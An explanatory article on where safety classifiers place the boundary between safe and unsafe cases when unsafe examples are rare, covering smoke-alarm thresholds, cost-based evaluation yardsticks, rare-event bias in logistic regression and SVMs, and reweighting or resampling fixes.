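# Where learned boundaries between safe and unsafe fall when unsafe examples are rare

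## What is a learned safety boundary, and when is it too permissive?

A safety classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort cases into safe and unsafe. Banks use such programs to check card payments, online platforms use them to check posts, and robot builders use them to stop a machine before it does damage. Usually, far more of the examples are safe than unsafe. Weiss's *Mining with Rarity* illustrates a rare class with a set of 937 satellite images for finding oil spills, only 41 of which contain a slick. The program has to learn a boundary between the two classes from data like these, and a boundary that leaves too much on the safe side lets dangerous cases through. Whether rarity makes the boundary too permissive is partly an empirical question, but it also depends on where the boundary should be, which people decide in different ways.

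### A smoke alarm as a boundary

A household smoke alarm has the same kind of boundary, except that engineers set it instead of a program learning it. The usual measure of smoke in the United States is obscuration, the percentage of a light beam that smoke blocks over one foot of air. Obscuration can serve as the score, which is the number a model (here, a device) gives a case. The alarm sounds once the score reaches a threshold, and the boundary is the set of all inputs whose score equals the threshold. The 2012 edition of the American standard lets manufacturers set the threshold anywhere between 0.5% and 4% per foot. *A Study on the Performance of Current Smoke Alarms* (Cleary, 2016) reports that the measured sensitivities of 45 alarm models covered nearly that whole range.

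Fires are the unsafe class here. The rare class that a system should catch is conventionally called the positive class, although some robotics papers call their unsafe examples negatives. The miss rate is the share of unsafe cases that the system treats as safe, such as fires that don't set off the alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that it treats as unsafe, such as cooking that sets off the alarm. A permissive boundary errs towards misses, and a conservative one errs towards false alarms.

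Prevalence is the share of all cases that are unsafe. It doesn't affect either error rate of a fixed boundary, because each rate is calculated within one class, but it determines how many misses and false alarms a household gets. Prevalence in the training data can differ from prevalence in use, because engineers often add or drop examples to even out the classes. Weiss (2012), in *Foundations of Imbalanced Learning*, points out that this doesn't change the underlying imbalance. He also notes that the same ratio can come with very different amounts of evidence, such as 10 unsafe cases and 1,000 safe ones, or 10,000 unsafe cases and a million safe ones.

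A boundary has a position, which is how far it lies towards one class, and an orientation, which is the direction it faces. Some of the alarms Cleary tested have a photoelectric sensor, which uses light, and others have an ionization sensor, in which smoke particles weaken a small electric current. If we plotted every fire and every instance of cooking on a graph, with obscuration on one axis and the drop in current on the other, a photoelectric alarm's boundary would be roughly a line at a fixed level of obscuration, and an ionization alarm's would be roughly a line at right angles to it. Making an alarm more sensitive shifts its line but doesn't change the orientation, which changes only with a different sensor or a combination of the two.

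In the tests, the type of sensor strongly affected which fires an alarm detected in time. All 14 models with only an ionization sensor sounded in time in every run with flaming foam, but only three did so with smouldering foam. Of the 14 purely photoelectric models, 13 passed the smouldering test and none passed the flaming one. Alarms also had to stay silent at up to 1.5% obscuration while hamburgers broiled, and 35 of the 45 models failed to do so in all three runs. No model passed all three tests. Changing the alarm threshold would have traded one failure for another, since a photoelectric alarm that reacts sooner to flaming foam also reacts sooner to cooking smoke.

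### Three yardsticks

A boundary is too permissive only by comparison with a better one. The oldest way to choose the better one is to count mistakes on cases at their natural prevalence and prefer the boundary with the fewest. This is the same as preferring the boundary with the highest *accuracy*, the share of cases classified correctly. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) notes that accuracy is highest when the classifier flags a case exactly if its probability of being unsafe exceeds 0.5. Standard learning algorithms use that threshold implicitly, according to Elkan (2001) in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. Accuracy is a problem when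 unsafe cases are rare because it gives them little weight. If 90% of cases are safe, performance on safe cases counts nine times as much as performance on unsafe ones.

Another measure is the plain average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. A smoke alarm that misses 20% of fires and sounds at 10% of dinners has an average error of 15%, however rare fires are. Researchers usually report one minus this average, called *balanced accuracy*. The best boundary by this measure flags a case when its probability of being unsafe exceeds the overall share of unsafe cases. Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues prove in *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* that, under mild conditions, a threshold tuned on data can reach this optimum as the data grow.

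The remaining yardstick is expected cost, and it needs a price for each kind of error. Let p be the probability that a case is unsafe. Flagging the case is a mistake if it is safe, so flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_false-alarm. Letting it pass is a mistake if it is unsafe, at an expected cost of p × c_miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when the first amount is no larger than the second, and solving for p gives the threshold:

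t = c_false-alarm / (c_false-alarm + c_miss)

With equal costs, t is 0.5. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, t is 0.01, and the system should flag cases that are almost certainly harmless. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses this reasoning to explain why animals panic so easily. Suppose fleeing costs 100 calories, and staying put when the noise really was a lion costs 10,000. Fleeing pays once the chance of a lion passes 1%. (The animal spends the 100 calories whether or not there is a lion, so the extra cost of a miss is 9,900, which is 99 times the cost of a false alarm.)

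When gains and losses vary from case to case, so does the threshold. In an illustration by Elkan, a bank that refuses a card payment loses $20 in goodwill if the payment was legitimate and gains $20 if it was fraudulent. If the bank approves the payment, it earns 2% of the amount if the payment was legitimate and loses the full amount if it was fraudulent. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud reaches about 4%, but a $100 payment only once the chance reaches about 15%.

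The formula assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 4% of the cases that score 0.04 are unsafe. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) notes that if they aren't, you have to either tune the threshold on data or correct the scores before applying the formula.

These yardsticks differ less than they seem to. Write π for prevalence. The expected cost per case is

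π × miss rate × c_miss + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate × c_false-alarm

When misses and false alarms count equally, this is just the number of errors. If a miss counts (1 − π)/π times as much as a false alarm, minimising it means minimising the average of the two classes' error rates. So anyone who judges a classifier by balanced accuracy is treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm at 1% prevalence, and 999 times as bad at 0.1%, probably without meaning to. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) also sorts common measures by how they weight the two kinds of error and how they treat class balance.

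Expected cost matters most of the three for safety, because only it requires someone to state how bad a miss is. The figures are hard to get, though, partly because false alarms do more than annoy people. UL Standards & Engagement's *Helping to Reduce Cooking Nuisance Alarms with UL 217* reports that when an installed smoke alarm fails in a fatal fire, the usual reason is that someone disconnected it, often to silence nuisance alarms, so enough false alarms can lead to a miss. When nobody can defend a single threshold, Flores and colleagues suggest judging a classifier over a range of plausible ones, say 5% to 20%.

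### Two bell curves

A small example shows how far apart the yardsticks can land. Suppose one measurement, x, describes each case. Safe cases follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean −1 and unsafe cases one with mean +1, both with a variance of 1. At any x, the height of the unsafe curve divided by the height of the safe curve is e^(2x). Multiplying by π/(1 − π) gives the odds that a case at x is unsafe, and the cheapest policy is to flag the case when those odds reach c_false-alarm / c_miss. Taking logarithms puts the boundary at

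x* = ½ ln[(1 − π)/π] + ½ ln[c_false-alarm / c_miss]

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) gives the same formula for people telling two noisy signals apart. The formula adds a term for prevalence to a term for how bad each kind of error is.

When prevalence is 50% and the two kinds of error are equally bad, both terms are zero and the boundary is at 0, halfway between the curves. It misses about 16% of unsafe cases and raises a false alarm on about 16% of safe ones. If prevalence falls to 1% and nothing else changes, the boundary moves to ½ ln 99, or about 2.30. This is well beyond the middle of the unsafe curve, so the boundary misses about 90% of unsafe cases. If a miss is then treated as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cost term is −2.30 and the boundary returns to 0.

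The table shows this for 10,000 cases, of which 100 are unsafe. In the last column, a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 99.

| Boundary | Misses | False alarms | Total errors | Average of the two rates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 16 | 1,571 | 1,587 | 16% | 3,140 |
| x = 1.15 (best if a miss costs 10) | 56 | 158 | 214 | 29% | 5,680 |
| x = 2.30 | 90 | 5 | 95 | 45% | 8,940 |
| Flag nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50% | 9,900 |

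The boundary at 2.30 makes the fewest errors of any boundary, about five fewer per 10,000 cases than a system that never flags anything. The formula uses the exact curves, as if the data were unlimited, so the 90% miss rate comes from counting a miss and a false alarm equally when unsafe cases are rare, not from a failure of learning. Even if a miss counts as much as ten false alarms, the resulting boundary misses more than half of the unsafe cases.

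The F-score and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which people often use instead of accuracy when data are imbalanced, can still lead to a permissive boundary. The F-score combines the share of unsafe cases caught with the share of flags that are correct, while the Matthews coefficient correlates the classifier's outputs with the true labels. Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, simulated two bell-shaped classes in two dimensions and found the threshold that maximised each measure. When the rare class made up 30% of cases, these thresholds caught between 61% and 87% of it. When it made up 1%, they caught 18% under an F-score weighted towards correct flags, 32% under the Matthews coefficient and 43% under an F-score weighted towards catching more of the rare class.

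### A warning about the word "conservative"

Statistics papers often call a classifier conservative when it rarely assigns the positive label. The boundary at 2.30 is very conservative in that sense but very permissive in the safety sense. *Detection and Discrimination of Auditory Alerts in Single- and Dual-Task Conditions*, an experiment on how well people notice alert sounds, likewise calls a listener's criterion "conservative" when the listener is less likely to report an alert. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), by contrast, calls the positive class the more conservative choice when misses are serious.

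Locke and Robinson use yet another sense, in which an observer is conservative if the criterion lies between the neutral point and the optimal one. At 1% prevalence and equal costs, a boundary at 1.5 would be conservative because it has moved only part of the way from 0 to 2.30. It would also flag more cases than the optimum does, so their usage agrees with the safety sense here. The two senses would disagree if the classes were balanced and misses were weighted more heavily than false alarms, because a criterion that was conservative in their sense would then flag fewer cases than the optimum. Readers of an unfamiliar paper therefore have to check which error the author has in mind.

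### How a boundary goes wrong

A high miss rate can have several causes, which need different fixes. The easiest to fix is a badly chosen threshold, as when the scores are fine but someone has left the threshold at 0.5 even though the relative harm of misses and false alarms implies 0.01. If the model instead gives unsafe cases probabilities that are too low, even a threshold based on those harms lets too many through. Moving the threshold still helps, provided there are enough unsafe cases to tune it on. A handful is too few to guarantee any particular miss rate.

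Changing the threshold can't fix a boundary based on the wrong combination of measurements. The bell-curve example has only one measurement, but real classifiers use many and have to learn from the unsafe examples which combination signals danger. A classifier that fails to learn this is like an ionization smoke alarm, which can be made sensitive enough to detect smouldering foam, but then cooking sets it off much more often.

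Some kinds of failure can also be absent, or nearly absent, from the data. Weiss draws a rare class made up of five separate regions, where the learned classifier handles the largest well but misses another completely. The overall miss rate can still be low because the missed region contributes so few examples. Gaps in the safe examples can cause errors too. After the hamburger test entered the American standard, Mensch, Veley and Cleary (2024), in *Performance of New Smoke Alarms and Aerosol Measurements*, used a wider range of cooking to test four models that had passed it. As a group, these models were not clearly better than older designs at staying silent.

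The model also learns from labelling errors, such as failures that people overlooked and marked safe, and these errors affect rare regions most. In another of Weiss's drawings, four mislabelled points inside a large region of the rare class leave the learned boundary where it was, while two inside a small region are enough to erase the boundary there. Bad labels are also the hardest of these faults to notice, because if the test set contains the same mistakes, the model's missed failures are scored as correct.

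## Where does a standard classifier put the boundary when unsafe examples are rare?

As in the two-bell-curve example, low prevalence alone moves the error-minimising boundary towards the unsafe class, which is rational if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. A real classifier also has to estimate the two curves from examples, and when only a handful of those are unsafe, poor estimates can misplace the boundary so that it makes more errors than necessary. A new threshold can fully reverse the rational shift but may not repair this distortion, because too few unsafe examples can also give the boundary the wrong angle.

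Most of the theory is about linear classifiers, whose boundary is a straight line, a plane or the equivalent in more dimensions. A linear classifier multiplies each measurement by a coefficient and adds the results to a constant, the intercept α. The coefficients form the slope β, so the score of a case x is s = α + β·x. The direction of β sets the boundary's orientation, and changing α shifts the boundary. *Logistic regression*, a widely used method, converts the score into a probability of being unsafe, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and chooses the α and β that make the training labels most probable. With a threshold of 0.5 on p, the boundary lies where s = 0.

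### The bias from small samples

King and Zeng (2001) show in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of a rare event, and that the error can matter even with thousands of observations. They describe a political science data set for predicting wars, in which each observation is a pair of countries in a particular year. Only 1,042 of the 303,814 observations were pairs at war.

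When unsafe examples are rare, a boundary that separates them from the safe examples tends to lie too close to the unsafe class, which makes it too permissive. An intuitive explanation is that the mildest of five unsafe examples is almost always more extreme than the mildest cases the class can produce, whereas thousands of safe examples show clearly how far the safe class extends towards the unsafe one.

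For two bell curves with the same spread, the size of the effect is easy to work out. The boundary with the fewest errors lies at

midpoint of the two means + ln[(1 − π)/π] / (distance between the means)

where π is prevalence. The classifier has to use an estimated distance. An estimate that is too small pushes the boundary out further than an equally large overestimate pulls it in, so on average the boundary lands too far out. In the two-bell-curve example at 1% prevalence, with ten unsafe examples and unlimited safe ones, the average position is about 2.36 instead of 2.30. A boundary there misses 91% of unsafe cases instead of 90%. The rational shift, from 0 to 2.30, is far larger.

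King and Zeng also derive a rough formula for the error in the intercept, for a model with one measurement and a slope fixed at 1. If n is the number of examples and π̄ the average probability of an event, the error is about

(π̄ − 0.5) / [n π̄ (1 − π̄)]

When unsafe examples are rare, this bias is approximately −1 divided by twice their number, regardless of how many safe examples there are. With five unsafe examples, the estimated odds of danger are about 10% too low, and with 200 they are about 0.25% too low.

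Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, makes the same point: problems arise when the number of rare cases is small, not when their share is small. He considers 20 events in a sample of 1,000 a problem, but says 200 in 10,000 may be fine and 2,000 in 100,000 are plenty, although the share is 2% each time. A sample of 100,000 with only 20 events may still produce substantial bias. He recommends Firth's method, which adds a penalty to the fitting procedure and removes most of the bias with almost no extra computation. King and Zeng compared it with their own correction and found that the answers almost always differed by less than half a percent. Neither method can supply missing information, and Allison advised a reader who had only two events among 214 cases to give up.

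Once safe examples are plentiful, additional ones contribute little. King and Zeng calculate that researchers could drop nearly 300,000 of the peaceful observations with only a minor effect on their conclusions. Dropping them raises the proportion of unsafe examples in the training data, so the intercept needs to be corrected, but the slope needs no correction if the model has the right form.

### What happens when safe examples are unlimited

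Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, analysed an extreme case that shows what the slope depends on. He kept the unsafe examples fixed and let the number of safe ones, N, grow without bound. He proved that under mild conditions the intercept falls towards minus infinity, roughly as −ln N, while the slope converges to a finite value.

His simplest illustration has one unsafe example, at x = 1, and safe examples that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The table gives his intercepts and slopes, and the boundary they imply. The last column gives the boundary that would make the fewest errors if unsafe cases followed a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 1 and were as rare in use as in training.

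| Safe examples | Intercept | Slope | Learned boundary | Boundary with fewest errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.19 | 1.575 | 2.03 | 2.80 |
| 100 | −5.15 | 1.071 | 4.81 | 5.11 |
| 1,000 | −7.42 | 1.011 | 7.34 | 7.41 |
| 10,000 | −9.71 | 1.002 | 9.69 | 9.71 |
| 100,000 | −12.01 | 1.000 | 12.01 | 12.01 |

Each time the number of safe examples grows tenfold, the learned boundary moves more than 2 units farther from them, which leaves the only unsafe example far on the safe side. The boundary that minimizes errors also moves away, and the two boundaries converge. The intercept should therefore diverge as unsafe examples become a smaller share of the data. Anyone who cares more about missed unsafe examples can undo the shift by lowering the threshold for classifying an example as unsafe.

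As the number of safe examples grows without limit, the slope β comes to depend on the unsafe examples only through their mean. Logistic regression fits best when a weighted average of the unsafe examples equals a weighted average of the safe ones. If p is the model's probability that an example is unsafe, each unsafe example has weight 1 − p and each safe example has weight p. Adding safe examples shrinks p towards zero everywhere, so the weights of the unsafe examples approach 1 and their weighted average becomes their plain mean, x̄. The weights of the safe examples become proportional to e^(β·x), and β takes whatever value gives the reweighted safe examples the mean x̄. If the safe class is a bell curve with mean μ₀ and covariance matrix Σ₀ (which describes its spread in each direction), then β = Σ₀⁻¹(x̄ − μ₀).

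Owen tested this on 29,812 chemical compounds, 608 of them biologically active, with six measurements each. He replaced all 608 active compounds with a single point at their mean and refitted the model. The intercept changed a lot, but the new scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with the original ones, so the two models ranked the compounds almost identically. The active compounds made up 2% of the data, so the limit can be a good guide at ordinary levels of imbalance.

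This result requires the safe class to surround the mean of the unsafe examples, meaning that some safe cases lie beyond that mean in every direction. In an example from Owen where they don't, the safe cases lie between 0 and 1, the two unsafe ones average 1.25, and the slope keeps growing. The safe class also mustn't produce extreme values too often. When Owen drew safe cases from a Cauchy distribution, which often produces them, the slope shrank towards zero, and the scores of safe and unsafe cases became nearly indistinguishable.

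Even when the conditions hold, the slope can require many safe examples to settle near its limit. Goldman and Zhang (2022), in *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, calculated how widely it varies around that limit. For a safe class with variance 1, the variance of the slope is e^(d²)(d² + 1)/N, where N is the number of safe examples and d is the distance between the means of the unsafe and safe examples. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 540 safe examples if d is 1, but about eight million if d is 3. The limit may therefore be a poor guide in practice for failures that look very different from normal operation.

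### When failures come in several kinds

Dependence on the mean is harmless when unsafe cases form one compact group, but it's a serious problem when they form several. For example, a robot's gripper might fail by crushing an object or by dropping it. The only measurement is grip force, in standard deviations from its normal average. If the training data contain nine crushed objects, all at +2, and one dropped object at −2, the mean of the failures is 1.6. In the limit, the slope is then also 1.6, and the score rises steadily with force. Drops get a lower score than about 98% of safe grips, so a threshold low enough to catch drops would also flag those safe grips. With five failures of each kind, the mean and slope would both be 0, and every grip would get the same score.

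Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the boundary's orientation is wrong. Owen suggests looking for clusters among the rare cases, fitting a separate logistic regression to each and pooling the predictions. He also suggests removing outliers or moving them towards the mean, which is risky in a safety setting because an outlier may be the only example of a particular kind of failure. Fitting separate models has a drawback too, because it divides an already small number of failures into even smaller groups.

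Other linear methods often share the weakness. Glasserman and Li (2021), in *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance*, studied a broad family of losses, the formulas that penalise a classifier for its errors during training. The resulting classifier depends on how fast the loss's weight on an unsafe example grows as that example's score falls. In logistic regression the weight levels off, so an example with a very low score counts hardly more than one with a low score. They prove that logistic regression has the same limit under infinite imbalance as every loss in the family whose weights grow more slowly than exponentially.

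Glasserman and Li also interpret the limiting slope. Among all distributions with the same mean as the unsafe examples, one most resembles the safe class, and the limiting slope is the best possible one for telling that distribution from the safe class. In the limit, then, logistic regression has the best slope for detecting the unsafe class that would be hardest to detect, given its mean. Glasserman and Li describe this as conservative about false positives, which in safety terms means permissive.

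With exponentially weighted losses, the arrangement of the unsafe examples continues to matter however many safe ones there are, because the weight on an unsafe example keeps growing as its score falls. One such loss is behind AdaBoost, a method that builds a classifier in rounds and concentrates on the examples that earlier rounds got wrong. An adjustable exponent between 0 and 1 sets the balance between misses and false alarms, and larger values penalise misses more. In numerical tests, the exponents ranked in opposite orders at low miss rates and low false-alarm rates, which suggests choosing the loss with the intended threshold in mind. The result is still a single straight boundary, so no cut-off on grip force can put both crushed and dropped objects on one side and safe grips on the other.

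### Eleven articles out of ten thousand

An early experiment with text shows how much damage the boundary's position can do by itself. In *Training text classifiers with SVM on very few positive examples*, Brank, Milić-Frayling and colleagues (2003) trained classifiers to recognise 16 categories of Reuters news articles. For each category they used 10,000 articles from outside it and between 8 and 1,024 from inside it. The articles inside the category stand in for the unsafe class. The classifiers were *support vector machines* (SVMs), which look for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes but can leave some training examples inside the margin or on the wrong side, with a penalty for doing so.

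Trained on 11 positive examples, the classifiers caught 1.0% of the positive articles in a test set of 302,323 articles. (The figure is 1.7% in a later part of the same study.) Their scores still ranked the articles fairly well. When Brank and colleagues lowered the threshold to the break-even point, where the share of positives caught equals the share of flags that are correct, both shares were 46%. The boundary was therefore usefully oriented but lay much too far towards the positive class.

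Brank and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to raise the penalty for missing a positive example during training. With a fivefold penalty, the classifiers caught every positive training article but only 8.1% of new positive articles. Larger penalties did almost nothing, because there were no training misses left to penalise. The penalty turned the boundary by 13.6 degrees on average, but the break-even point fell slightly, to 45.4%. The second remedy kept the boundary's orientation and moved the threshold. They held out one fifth of the training data at a time, found the threshold that worked best on it and averaged the five thresholds. The table shows the F-score on new articles, averaged over the categories.

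| Positive training examples | Default | Penalty for misses × 100 | Threshold from held-out data | Best possible threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 128 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 1,024 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Moving the threshold helped a lot with 11 positive examples and noticeably with 128. With 1,024 it did slight harm, because the default was already good. Even with the best possible threshold, shown in the last column, the score rises from 0.47 to 0.69 as positive examples are added, and that part of the gap comes from the boundary's orientation.

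Some of the 99% miss rate reflects the design of the experiment. Only 0.1% of the training articles were positive, but one of the larger categories made up 11% of the test set, so the training data greatly exaggerated how rare it was. Prevalence can't be the whole explanation, though. In many categories, a boundary existed that would have classified every training article correctly. The SVM still left most of the 11 positives on the wrong side because this allowed a wider margin, so its boundary was distorted even if judged only by overall accuracy.

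Brank and colleagues also noticed that, with 11 examples, the scores of the positive training articles bore hardly any relation to the scores of new positive articles, which were much lower. Simple bias formulas don't explain this.

### Why training scores mislead

Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, give a mathematical account of this gap. Their model resembles the two-bell-curve example, but with many measurements instead of one. A share π of cases is unsafe. Unsafe cases scatter around a centre μ and safe ones around −μ, with a variance of 1 in every direction. The length of μ, written m, is the strength of the signal. They let the number of measurements, d, grow in proportion to the number of training examples, n, whereas Owen's analysis keeps the number of measurements fixed while safe examples accumulate.

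With enough measurements per example, a straight boundary can separate the safe and unsafe training examples perfectly, even if the classes themselves overlap. The SVM then finds the separating boundary with the widest margin, and logistic regression approaches the same boundary if training continues long enough. That boundary still misclassifies some new cases.

This happens because, with thousands of measurements, every training example has some peculiarities that no other example shares, and the classifier can use them to push the example's score towards the correct side. A new case gets no such push. In the theory, the average squared push over the training set can't exceed d/n, up to a scaling factor, so the classifier has a limited "overfitting budget". The margin is widest when the classifier uses this budget only on examples that would otherwise fall short of the margin, and pushes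 each one exactly as far as the margin. The scores of new cases therefore follow a bell curve, while the training scores follow the same curve with its lower end cut off and piled up at the margin.

The rare class suffers more because the limit on pushes applies to the average over all examples, safe and unsafe together. If 2% of the examples are unsafe, large pushes for those raise the average only slightly. The widest margin then comes from a boundary close to the unsafe class, where few of the many safe examples need a push but a large share of the unsafe ones do. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 4,000 measurements and 15% unsafe cases, more than half of the unsafe training scores had piled up at the margin. New unsafe cases often landed on the wrong side of the boundary because they didn't get the push.

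The theory also separates position from orientation. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the learned direction and the true one, so that ρ = 1 means a perfect orientation. Let β₀ be the intercept when the slope has length 1, and let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For new cases,

miss rate = Φ(−ρm − β₀)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−ρm + β₀)

When unsafe examples are the minority, Lyu and colleagues show that β₀ is negative, so the miss rate exceeds the false-alarm rate. Suppose m = 1.75, ρm = 1 and β₀ = −0.8. The classifier then misses 42% of unsafe cases and raises false alarms on 4% of safe ones. Moving the boundary back until β₀ = 0 makes both rates 16%. If its orientation were also perfect, both would be 4%. Moving the boundary therefore removes 26 of the 38 percentage points of excess misses, and only a better orientation could remove the other 12.

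Lyu and colleagues judge boundaries by the average of the two error rates. If they used plain accuracy instead, some of the shift towards the unsafe class would be right, as in the two-bell-curve example. The boundary's poor orientation makes the classifier worse by either measure. The theory also shows that, even with the boundary in the best position, both error rates rise as the unsafe class becomes rarer and the total number of examples stays the same.

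They checked the predicted pile-up on three real data sets:

- **Cells.** They distinguished two types of immune cell by the activity of 2,000 genes. The training set had 953 cells, 20% of them from the rarer type.
- **Images.** They distinguished deer from dogs in 555 small photographs, 10% of them of deer. A neural network had converted each photograph into 512 numbers.
- **Film reviews.** They distinguished negative from positive reviews in a set of 6,377, of which 2% were negative. A language model had converted each review into 768 numbers.

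In all three checks, two bell curves with their ends cut off at the margin fitted the training scores well, and the rarer class had lower accuracy on new cases. These results support the mechanism in data that aren't exactly bell-shaped. They are weaker evidence about real safety data, because the researchers created the imbalance themselves by discarding examples from one class.

### Shifting the boundary without turning it

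A natural response is to demand a wider margin on the unsafe side. In place of a margin κ for both classes, the classifier must keep unsafe training examples at a distance of at least τκ and safe ones at a distance of at least κ, for some τ above 1. Lyu and colleagues prove that, when a straight boundary can separate the training data, this changes only the position. The orientation is exactly the same for every positive τ, and the intercept becomes

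β₀(τ) = β₀(1) + κ(1) × (τ − 1)/(τ + 1)

where β₀(1) and κ(1) are the values for equal margins.

In any direction, there is a gap between the nearest safe and the nearest unsafe training example. Equal margins put the boundary in the middle of the gap, while a τ of 3 divides the gap three to one. Either way, the width of the gap limits the margins, so the best direction is the one with the widest gap.

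Changing the threshold can therefore do everything that unequal margins of this kind can. It can also do more, because unequal margins keep the boundary inside the gap for every positive τ, and in extreme cases the theory's best boundary lies outside the gap. In less extreme cases, the best τ is roughly proportional to the square root of 1/π. The proof depends on perfect separation and a fixed set of measurements, so it doesn't rule out unequal margins doing more than a new threshold while a whole neural network is learning.

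### When a better position is enough

Whether a shift helps depends on the strength of the signal. Lyu and colleagues analysed what happens as the number of measurements grows, the unsafe class becomes rarer and the signal becomes stronger, each at its own rate. Their conditions become easier to read in terms of k, the number of measurements divided by the number of unsafe training examples:

- **Strong signal (k well below m²).** Both error rates approach zero with equal margins, so rebalancing is unnecessary.
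- **Moderate signal (k well above m² but well below m⁴).** With equal margins, the miss rate approaches 100% and the false-alarm rate approaches zero. With suitable unequal margins, both approach zero, so rebalancing is decisive.
- **Weak signal (k well above m⁴).** No choice of margins does better than guessing, so rebalancing is useless.

A simpler classifier shows where these limits come from. It scores each case by multiplying each measurement by the matching measurement of the average unsafe training example and adding up the products. A new unsafe case scores about m² on average and a new safe case about −m². An unsafe training example scores about m² + k because it is part of the average it is compared with. A threshold halfway between the two classes' training scores is therefore at k/2, although it should be at 0. This error hardly matters when m² is much larger than k, but when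 m² is smaller than k/2, most new unsafe cases fall below the threshold.

The table shows the results for 10,000 measurements and 100 unsafe training examples, so k = 100. The calculation assumes that safe examples are plentiful.

| Signal (m²) | New unsafe cases score | Unsafe training examples score | Miss rate with threshold halfway (50) | Miss rate with threshold at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 500 | about 0% | about 0% |
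| 25 | 25 | 125 | 99% | 1% |
| 1 | 1 | 101 | about 100% | 46% |

With a threshold at 0, the false-alarm rate equals the miss rate. In the middle row, the classifier has learned a good orientation for the boundary but still misses 99% of unsafe cases, only because the threshold chosen from the training scores is wrong. In the last row, it has learned almost nothing about which direction separates unsafe cases from safe ones, although a classifier that knew the true direction could get both error rates down to 16%.

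The number of unsafe examples appears in k, but their share doesn't, which agrees with Allison's point about small samples. The limits describe trends as the numbers grow, and Lyu and colleagues don't offer them as exact cut-offs for a particular data set. Nobody knows m in advance either. A plot of scores on held-out cases gives a rough indication, because it shows whether any threshold separates the two classes. Training scores can't show this because they look well separated in every row of the table.

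Held-out cases are also needed to set the threshold according to how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, because that calculation requires accurate probabilities. In simulations with 1,000 examples and 500 measurements, Lyu and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities became less accurate as the unsafe class became rarer, even with the best possible margins.

### Curved boundaries and deep networks

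Some of these results carry over to curved boundaries, because a boundary that is curved in the original measurements can be straight once more measurements are added. In the gripper example, an engineer could add the square of the force as a second measurement. Crushed and dropped objects both have a large square, so a linear classifier could learn to flag both ends. If Owen's conditions held for the enlarged set of measurements, logistic regression would still depend on the failures only through their mean, but that mean would now include the average square. But the engineer has to know which measurement to add, and every addition raises the ratio of measurements to unsafe examples.

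Methods that build curved boundaries directly may not follow the same rules. Owen expects that replacing all the rare cases with their mean would greatly change a classification tree, which divides cases by a sequence of yes-or-no questions. A tree can put crushed and dropped objects in separate regions, but it then needs enough examples of each, and Weiss found that small regions are the most vulnerable to a few wrong labels. So the mean-only result applies to particular linear methods, while the need for enough unsafe examples is more general.

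For deep networks, the linear theory applies most directly to the last layer. The earlier layers convert an image or text into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer is usually a linear classifier on those features. Engineers often take a network that someone else has trained, freeze its earlier layers and train only a new last layer on their own data. Lyu and colleagues did this when they tested the theory on images and text, and the training scores piled up as predicted.

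Their networks had an advantage that a safety classifier might lack. The image network had already learned from a training set in which deer were as common as dogs, and the text network from one with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Imbalance affected only the last layer, and the features already separated the classes well. If a whole network learns from data with few failures, its features may not represent what those failures have in common. Lyu and colleagues leave this case open, but note that severely imbalanced data tend to make models rely on spurious features, which correlate with the label in the training data but not in general.

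## Can reweighting, resampling or unequal margins move the boundary back?

When a classifier misses too many unsafe cases, engineers often change how they train it and leave the threshold at 0.5. They can give unsafe examples more weight, discard some safe examples, duplicate unsafe ones, or require a wider margin on the unsafe side. Any of these can move the boundary back towards the safe class. But in simple models they achieve little that a lower threshold wouldn't, and in networks that fit their training data perfectly, class weights and duplicates have almost no effect. Each correction also implies a judgement about how bad a miss is, which the engineer may never have considered.

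### Three routes to the same shift

Logistic regression chooses the coefficients that minimize the total penalty over the training examples. An unsafe example with score s has a penalty of ln(1 + e^(−s)), which is small when the score is high. A *class weight* multiplies the penalty for every unsafe example by a constant w. With w = 99, unsafe examples count as if they were 99 times as common, so the model learns odds of danger that are 99 times too high. The score is the logarithm of the odds, so every score rises by ln 99, or about 4.6. If the model has the right form, only the intercept changes, so the boundary shifts without turning.

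*Oversampling* by copying has the same effect, since an unsafe example plus 98 copies of it carries the same total penalty as one example with a weight of 99. *Undersampling* keeps every unsafe example but only a random share of the safe ones, and keeping one in 99 again makes the odds 99 times too high. In the two-bell-curve example at 1% prevalence, each of these corrections moves the boundary from 2.30 back to 0, as does lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01.

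The corrections differ in how much information they preserve. King and Zeng calculated that discarding most of the safe examples loses little information, and Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proves that in theory it loses no precision as long as the remaining safe examples far outnumber the unsafe ones. Copying unsafe examples can make the estimates less precise than leaving the data unchanged. If each unsafe example gets a random number of extra copies, averaging one, the variance of the estimates rises by 25%, because chance gives some examples more influence than others.

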